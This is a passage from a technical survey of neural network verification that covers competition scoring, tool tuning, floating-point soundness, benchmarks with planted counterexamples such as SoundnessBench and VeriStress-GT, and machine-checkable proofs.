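Longer time limits hardly changed the result. To compare tools at equal cost, König divided the time limit for graphics processors by 46.9, the ratio of two rental prices, leaving about 77 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 MNIST and 1,819 CIFAR-10 instances, 11 fewer than with a full hour.

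The radius mattered more. Among the five verifiers that ran without a graphics processor, Marabou was weak on the MNIST networks at small radii but competitive at large ones. At 0.012 it solved 20 instances that the other four could not. Across nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 such instances, the most of the five. A ranking at one radius can therefore be wrong at another, even on the same networks.

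Running several tools can help when they have different strengths. Neurify and VeriNet, two of the five, solved 915 and 841 CIFAR-10 instances when run separately. Running both for half an hour each solved 963, 5% more than Neurify alone solved in the same total time. On MNIST, combining the best two gained only 1%.

König then analysed the results of VNN-COMP 2022 in the same way and found that α,β-CROWN clearly dominated the other tools that used graphics processors. Marabou solved only 122 convolutional and residual instances, compared with 312 for α,β-CROWN, but it was the only tool to solve 36 of those 122.

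The thesis attributes α,β-CROWN's stronger showing in the competition mainly to the small number of networks there, 17 image classifiers for local robustness. Tuning is an equally plausible cause, because competitors had adapted their tools to the benchmarks, while the 79-network study used default settings. Separating the two explanations would require running the same tools on the same networks with both default and tuned settings. The study also predates 2023, so its rankings no longer apply to current versions, though its warning about relying on a single ranking still holds.

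### Tuning for each benchmark

The main complaint about VNN-COMP results is that they measure the performance of tools configured by their own developers. König and colleagues note that competitors see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt both their code and their settings. An ordinary user runs a tool with its default settings, and many verifiers have dozens of them.

The NNV team chooses a sequence of methods for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and asks people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. Configuring these tools has become a research topic. Kaulen and Hoos published *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN* in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues cite it to show how complex the task is.

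To limit tuning, the organisers require teams to fix their parameters before the final test sets become public. Teams can still tune their tools to the networks, which often stay the same for years. The organisers acknowledge this, and the 2026 report lists reducing tool tuning as a goal for future competitions.

Allowing some tuning is arguably reasonable because it shows what a method can achieve, and a company that verifies one network many times could tune its verifier too. König and colleagues consider both perspectives valid. Heavy tuning is not essential for a good result. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, finished fourth in 2026 despite 94 wrong answers.

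A competition score is therefore best read as an estimate of what an expert could get from the tool on similar networks. Someone with a different network should expect less from the default settings and try two or three tools on a small sample before choosing one. Organisers could measure the difference by running every tool a second time with one fixed configuration for all benchmarks.

### What a paper should state

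A result on a verification benchmark is comparable with others only if the paper gives:

- the exact weight file, preferably with a checksum, and where normalisation takes place
- the radius and its scale, whether the ball is clipped, and whether the property covers all wrong classes or one
- which images the authors used, whether misclassified ones count, and how many images each filter removed
- the numbers of proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, errors and wrong answers, each listed separately
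- the time limit, whether it includes startup, and the processor, graphics processor and memory
- the version of every verifier, its settings, and the instances on which the authors tuned them
- which figures for competing tools come from new runs and which from earlier papers

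## Checking whether the answers are right

Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but an "unsat" answer usually comes with nothing to check. VNN-COMP accepts "unsat" answers by default. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, a tool that reports a counterexample must produce a valid one. If none does, every "unsat" answer on that instance counts as correct.

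Troxell and colleagues point out that this practice assumes verifiers are sound, although several recent papers have found bugs in them. They also write that the competition uses a majority vote when tools disagree because of numerical tolerances, but the written rules for 2025 and 2026 do not mention a vote.

### Unsat answers that are not proofs

SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, also reports "unsat" when the outputs it has sampled stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the competition still credited SobolBox with 204 of them, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and gave it full marks on LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench. Almost all of these answers are probably correct, because other tools proved at least as many properties on every benchmark involved except cGAN. On cGAN, SobolBox received credit for nine "unsat"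 answers and each of the two leading tools for eight, so one of SobolBox's nine may be for an instance that nobody has proved.

The methods listed for NNV and n2v also include a statistical one that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The results do not show which of the tools' answers came from it.

The largest open question in the 2026 results is whether ACT's answers on the ViT benchmark of small vision transformers are correct. ACT reported all 200 instances as unsat, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples, so other tools could not refute ACT's answers with a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues publish the result without explaining it, and ACT's own description does not mention transformers.

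There is some reason to doubt ACT's answers. On the first 96 instances, ACT took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds per instance, while α,β-CROWN took 1 to 55 seconds on those it solved. ACT's uniform times suggest that it ran a single pass without branch and bound, but the filter had also removed the images that a single CROWN-like pass could easily prove. On CIFAR-100, which has a similar filter, ACT proved 35 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also gave seven wrong answers on the distribution-shift benchmark.

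PGD with 1,000 restarts had found no counterexample for any of the 200 images, so most of the properties may well be true. ACT may also have better bounds for transformers than its competitors, and no published evidence shows that any of its answers is wrong. But even 200 correct answers would not show that ACT's reasoning is valid, since a faulty program can give a correct answer.

A simple test would be to run ACT on the images that the filter discarded because of a counterexample, using the same network and radius. If ACT reported "unsat" for any of them, it would have a bug.

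ACT's result lowered the other tools' scores on ViT, because each score is a percentage of the best tool's points. α,β-CROWN earned 1,230 points and would have scored 100 without ACT, but it scored 61.5 because ACT earned 2,000. Vibecheck's score fell from 90.2 to 55.5. The final order of the tools would have been the same either way. Thirteen valid counterexamples would have been enough to make ACT's total negative, since 187 × 10 − 13 × 150 = −80.

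ACT checks for faulty bounds by running the network on sampled inputs and looking for values outside the limits it has computed. In the two-ReLU example at ε = 0.1, y1 can reach 0.2. If a bug gave an upper limit of 0.1, a quarter of random inputs would expose it, but if the limit were 0.19, only one in 400 would. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, random inputs almost never come close to the extremes, so this check catches only large errors.

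### Exact proofs and rounded networks

Most verifiers treat a network as an exact mathematical function and ignore the rounding in the 32-bit arithmetic it runs on. Even the two-ReLU example can give three different answers for one input. At the example's critical radius of 0.15, the corner (0.65, 0.35) of the ball is an exact tie. The table shows the effect of rounding the inputs, the constant 0.3 and each result.

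| Arithmetic | y0 | y1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tie |
| 32-bit | 0.30000001 | 0.29999998 | Class 0 |
| 64-bit | 0.29999999999999999 | 0.30000000000000004 | Class 1 |

The order of operations also affects the result. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 0.3 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 0.3 gives 0.3. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add the terms of a sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

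Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate proofs about trained networks. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust on it. They then searched near the decision boundary and found permitted inputs that the real network misclassified, each of which refutes a robustness claim by the verifier.

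In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) instead built the error into the network. They targeted the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, adding neurons whose weights differed so much in size that rounding changed the result, as in the sum with 100,000,000. Because the verifier and the running network calculated different values, the researchers could hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes the network's answer, in a network that the verifier reported as robust. Adding very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected that others would be possible.

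A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the resulting interval always contains the exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because the deployed network does not compute the exact output. In the example with 100,000,000, a careful 64-bit verifier would prove that the result is within a millionth of 0.3, while the 32-bit network could still return 0. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

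These attacks need a malicious network or an input very close to the decision boundary, so they do not show that ordinary proofs are often wrong. For a network from a trusted source, a reasonable precaution is to require a proved margin larger than the possible rounding error. A 32-bit sum of 784 products, added in any order, is off by at most about 784 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00005 times the total of their absolute values. A verifier can allow for this error at every layer, although this loosens its bounds. For the sum with 100,000,000, the allowance would be about 36, so the verifier would correctly fail to prove anything.

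Developers claim different guarantees for their tools. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs, but it ran on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so their claim may not cover all of its competition results.

### When a counterexample is valid

Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found inputs that were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The only difference in ranking between the two sets was the swap between NNV and nnenum that Kaulen and colleagues report.

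A tolerance on the input has a more serious drawback, because it enlarges the ball. One tool can then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample just outside the original ball, and both answers count as correct. In 2026 the organisers therefore checked inputs against the exact limits. They ran each input through fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and ONNX and ignored any output the tool supplied.

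| Input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Within the exact limits | Violates the property exactly | Full points, and tools that answered "unsat" lose 150 |
| Within the exact limits | Misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but no penalty for "unsat" |
| Within the exact limits | Misses by more than 10⁻⁴ | The tool loses 150 points |
| Outside the limits | Any | The tool loses 150 points |

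Contradictory answers can still count as correct under the second row. This seems to have happened on the adaptive cruise control benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, with 34 proofs (unsat) and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Each of those two tools must therefore have received credit for a counterexample on at least one instance that α,β-CROWN reported as unsat, yet no tool received a penalty.

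Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details. The reference run can also differ between teams, because it uses the processor of whichever machine the team chose. Benchmark authors can avoid most of these disputes by leaving out instances whose smallest margin is likely to be within 10⁻⁴ of zero.

The official count of wrong answers includes false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Most are counterexample failures, so the count is a poor measure of how often verifiers prove false properties. In 2026 the count for the regular track was 1,135, including 955 from Agate. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them.

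### SoundnessBench

The best way to catch a false proof is to use an instance with a known counterexample. Ordinary sat instances are poor tests because their counterexamples are easy to find. On CIFAR-100, for example, even SuperSimple found all 33 known counterexamples. A tool that finds a counterexample stops before running the code that computes bounds, so a bug in that code goes unnoticed. To avoid this, testers can switch off the tool's attack or use counterexamples that attacks rarely find.

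SoundnessBench takes the second approach. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, and the α,β-CROWN team later brought it into VNN-COMP. For each chosen input x₀ with correct class y, they pick a point x_c in the ball and a wrong class k before training. The network then has to misclassify x_c but classify the points that an attack finds correctly. In essence, training minimises

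L_adv + max(0, f_y(x_c) − f_k(x_c) + λ),

where L_adv is the adversarial training loss and λ is a small margin. Suppose the correct class scores 1.2 at x_c, the wrong class scores 0.9, and λ = 0.01. The second term is then 0.31, and it falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. Training does not push the lead any further, because a large misclassified region would be easier for an attack to find.

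The two terms conflict because adversarial training tends to remove the planted counterexample, while the second term restores it. PGD also tends to find new weak points while old ones return, so the method keeps several recent adversarial perturbations for each input and trains on all of them. The full benchmark includes ordinary instances without a planted counterexample, so a tool cannot do well just by never reporting "unsat". The benchmark exposed real bugs in published verifiers, including Marabou, as well as bugs that Zhou and colleagues had inserted deliberately.

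The 2026 VNN-COMP version has 60 instances on two networks, one feedforward and one residual. Five tools proved 14 of the properties, and α,β-CROWN falsified another 45.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100.0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
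| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The counterexamples were well hidden. SuperSimple found none, and α,β-CROWN needed at least 20 seconds for each one. But α,β-CROWN proved each of the true properties in under a second. The benchmark is therefore a strong test for false proofs but a weak test of whether a tool can prove difficult properties.

α,β-CROWN's single wrong answer cost it first place on this benchmark. It earned 59 × 10 − 150 = 440 points, compared with 530 for Vibecheck. If it had returned "unknown" instead, it would have earned 590 points, for a score of 100, and Vibecheck would have scored 89.8. The organisers do not say what was wrong. They list the instance as undecided, and an uncontradicted "unsat" would have counted as correct, so the tool most likely returned an invalid counterexample.

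NeuralSAT's eight wrong answers were all on instances where α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples. They could be false proofs or invalid counterexamples, and the results do not show which.

### SAT ReLU

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU from 100 logical formulas whose answers are known in advance. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false or x5 is true". Half of the formulas have a solution. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, and a counterexample exists for that network exactly when the formula has a solution.

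The network receives one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A ReLU can measure whether a clause fails. For "x1 is true or x2 is true", ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is 1 if both variables are 0 and 0 if either is 1. The first output can then be

y1 = 1 − (the sum of these values over all clauses),

which reaches 1 only if no clause fails. The second output has to reject values strictly between 0 and 1. One way to do this is to add up

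ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

over all variables. Each term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The property file asks for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. This construction uses one ReLU per clause and two per variable, the same numbers that Ladner and colleagues give for the benchmark.

A formula with two variables shows why the second output is necessary. It has four clauses, which together rule out all four combinations of true and false:

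- x1 or x2
- x1 or not x2
- not x1 or x2
- not x1 or not x2

Each combination of zeros and ones violates exactly one clause, so y1 = 0 and there is no solution. But at x1 = x2 = 0.5, all four ReLUs return zero and y1 = 1. Only the second output, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 here, excludes this false solution. Proving that no solution exists may be difficult for a verifier that handles the two outputs separately.

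Four tools solved all 100 instances in 2026. ACT received no penalties, but it found all 50 counterexamples and proved only one property, so its result is little evidence of whether its proofs are reliable. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers, all on formulas with a solution, and scored zero.

Valid counterexamples lie exactly at zeros and ones, so a tool that stops its search slightly too early can easily fail the competition's check. In the construction above, a value of 0.00005 instead of 0 gives y2 = 0.00005, which is within the organisers' tolerance. With a value of 0.001, the tool would lose 150 points.

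In the benchmark's 2026 list, every even-numbered instance is sat and every odd-numbered one is unsat. Shuffling the list would remove this pattern. A false proof on a benchmark with known answers may currently go unpenalised if no tool finds the counterexample. The organisers say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth.

### VeriStress-GT

*VeriStress-GT*, the generator by Troxell and colleagues, produces instances that are robust by construction. It covers fully connected, convolutional, attention and polynomial networks, and a user can make each kind of instance harder without changing its answer.

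One method, called mutually exclusive activation patterns, uses pairs of ReLUs that cannot both be inactive. Suppose a weighted sum t of the inputs ranges from −1 to 1 over the ball, and the network computes

r = max(ReLU(t + 0.1), ReLU(−t + 0.1)).

At least one of the two ReLU inputs is always positive, and r = |t| + 0.1. If r is the correct class's output and the other outputs are zero, the network is robust with a margin of at least 0.1. Interval bounds treat the two ReLUs separately, and each can be zero, so they only prove r ≥ 0. The number of such pairs controls the difficulty. With many pairs, the correct class's output is the smallest r, so the verifier has to show that r is positive for every pair.

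Another method makes the network constant on the ball. For an input x between 0.4 and 0.6, the expression

2 + ReLU(0.4 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6)

is always exactly 2. Any network placed after this layer receives the same value for every input in the ball, so its answer cannot change, however large it is. Troxell and colleagues vary the depth and width of this second network. Interval bounds should solve such an instance in one pass, so a failure usually points to missing operators, insufficient memory or rounding. For example, a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ in the first layer would grow to 0.004 if later layers widened the intervals by a factor of 400,000.

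The generator can also start from an ordinary network and choose a radius just below the critical one. In the two-ReLU example, 0.999 of the critical radius gives ε = 0.14985 and a smallest margin of 0.0003. At 0.9999, the smallest margin is only 0.00003, which is below the competition's output tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so the competition would accept a false counterexample. These instances test whether a verifier's tolerances are small enough to distinguish a property that barely holds from one that is violated.

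The labels from this last method are less independent than the others, because they rely on an integer-programming solver that also rounds its calculations. An error of one part in 1,000 is unlikely on a small network with ordinary weights, but Zombori and colleagues got a wrong answer from a verifier that used the same kind of solver.

Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and report one implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. They also propose a Difficulty Profile, a set of measurable quantities that describe different causes of difficulty, which running time alone cannot distinguish. The two-ReLU example at 0.999 of its critical radius has a tiny margin, but CROWN's bound on it is exact, so any failure would come from numerical error. The instance with mutually exclusive ReLUs has a larger margin of 0.1, but interval bounds are too loose to verify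 it. A developer would fix the first with more precise arithmetic and the second with tighter bounds or splitting.

VeriStress-GT cannot catch a false proof directly, because every property it generates is true and a program that always answered "unsat" would get everything right. The benchmark is useful for finding missed proofs and false counterexamples, and it complements SoundnessBench. Its critical-radius method could also produce false properties, since the same calculation gives the nearest counterexample. In the two-ReLU example, only about one in a million points of the square is misclassified at 1.001 times the critical radius.

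### How much synthetic networks reveal

Synthetic networks are unlike trained ones. SAT ReLU networks have one hidden layer and encode logic, and many of the VeriStress-GT networks have special structures that ordinary training would not produce. The share of synthetic instances that a tool solves therefore poorly predicts its performance on an image classifier.

The objection that test networks are artificial is much weaker when a test finds an error. A verifier is supposed to be sound on every network it accepts, so a single false proof shows that it has a bug. The same code may process trained networks, so the developer has to find out whether the bug affects them too.

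Passing the tests is weaker evidence, because they only cover the operations in their own networks. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has convolutions and ReLUs but no attention layers, so a tool could pass it with a faulty bound for softmax. A team that wants to verify transformers should test its tool on transformers with planted counterexamples. The original SoundnessBench, by Zhou and colleagues, includes vision transformers for this purpose, and the ViT benchmark refers readers to it.

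Testing also cannot show how often a verifier is wrong on ordinary instances. Developers choose the planted counterexamples to be difficult, so a verifier may produce false proofs on them much more often than in normal use. A verifier may also pass all 45 known sat instances in SoundnessBench and still be wrong on a network with a rare combination of layers and weights.

### Proofs that a computer can check

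A verifier can also produce a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Users then have to trust only the checker, which can be far smaller than the verifier. For ReLU networks, the proof is usually a tree. Each branch fixes the sign of one ReLU's input, and each leaf contains a short argument that no counterexample exists in that case.

The two-ReLU example at ε = 0.1 needs one branching point. In the case x1 ≥ x2, a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

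x1 ≤ 0.6

−x2 ≤ −0.4

−x1 + x2 ≤ −0.3

The first two inequalities come from the limits of the ball, and the third is the condition that y1 is at least 0.3. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The other case works the same way with x1 and x2 exchanged. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover everything and that the sums are correct. It can use exact fractions, so its arithmetic introduces no rounding errors.

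Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. In general, the checker must multiply each inequality by a non-negative number supplied by the verifier before adding the inequalities together. A real proof must also justify the limits on every unstable ReLU, because the straight lines that replace it depend on those limits.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this kind of proof to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. On ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced a proof in almost all cases with little extra running time. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) then began work on a checker in Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic and can prove properties of the checker itself.

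The proof grows with the size of the search. β-CROWN averages 208,018 cases per property on the OVAL Base network, of which roughly 100,000 would be final cases. Storing just one 32-bit multiplier for each of the 3,172 neurons in every final case would take more than a gigabyte per property. Better bounds reduce the number of cases, but methods such as GCP-CROWN rely on additional inequalities that the proof would also have to justify.

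Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, whose group develops NeuralSAT, use a smaller format that stores only the tree of ReLU signs. The checker calculates the bounds for each final case itself, which takes less storage but more time. Several tools can use the same checker because the format does not depend on one verifier. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) extended proof production to verifiers that first replace the network with a simpler one. Their proofs also show that the replacement is valid for the original network.

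No tool had to supply proofs in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. The organisers could start by asking for a proof only when one tool reports "unsat" and all others leave the instance undecided, which would limit the extra work.

This would not have settled the ViT result in 2026, because the proof formats above are designed for ReLU networks. A checker for transformers would also need verified bounds for softmax and for products of two variables. Until one exists, other researchers would have to recalculate ACT's bounds with independent code to check the result.
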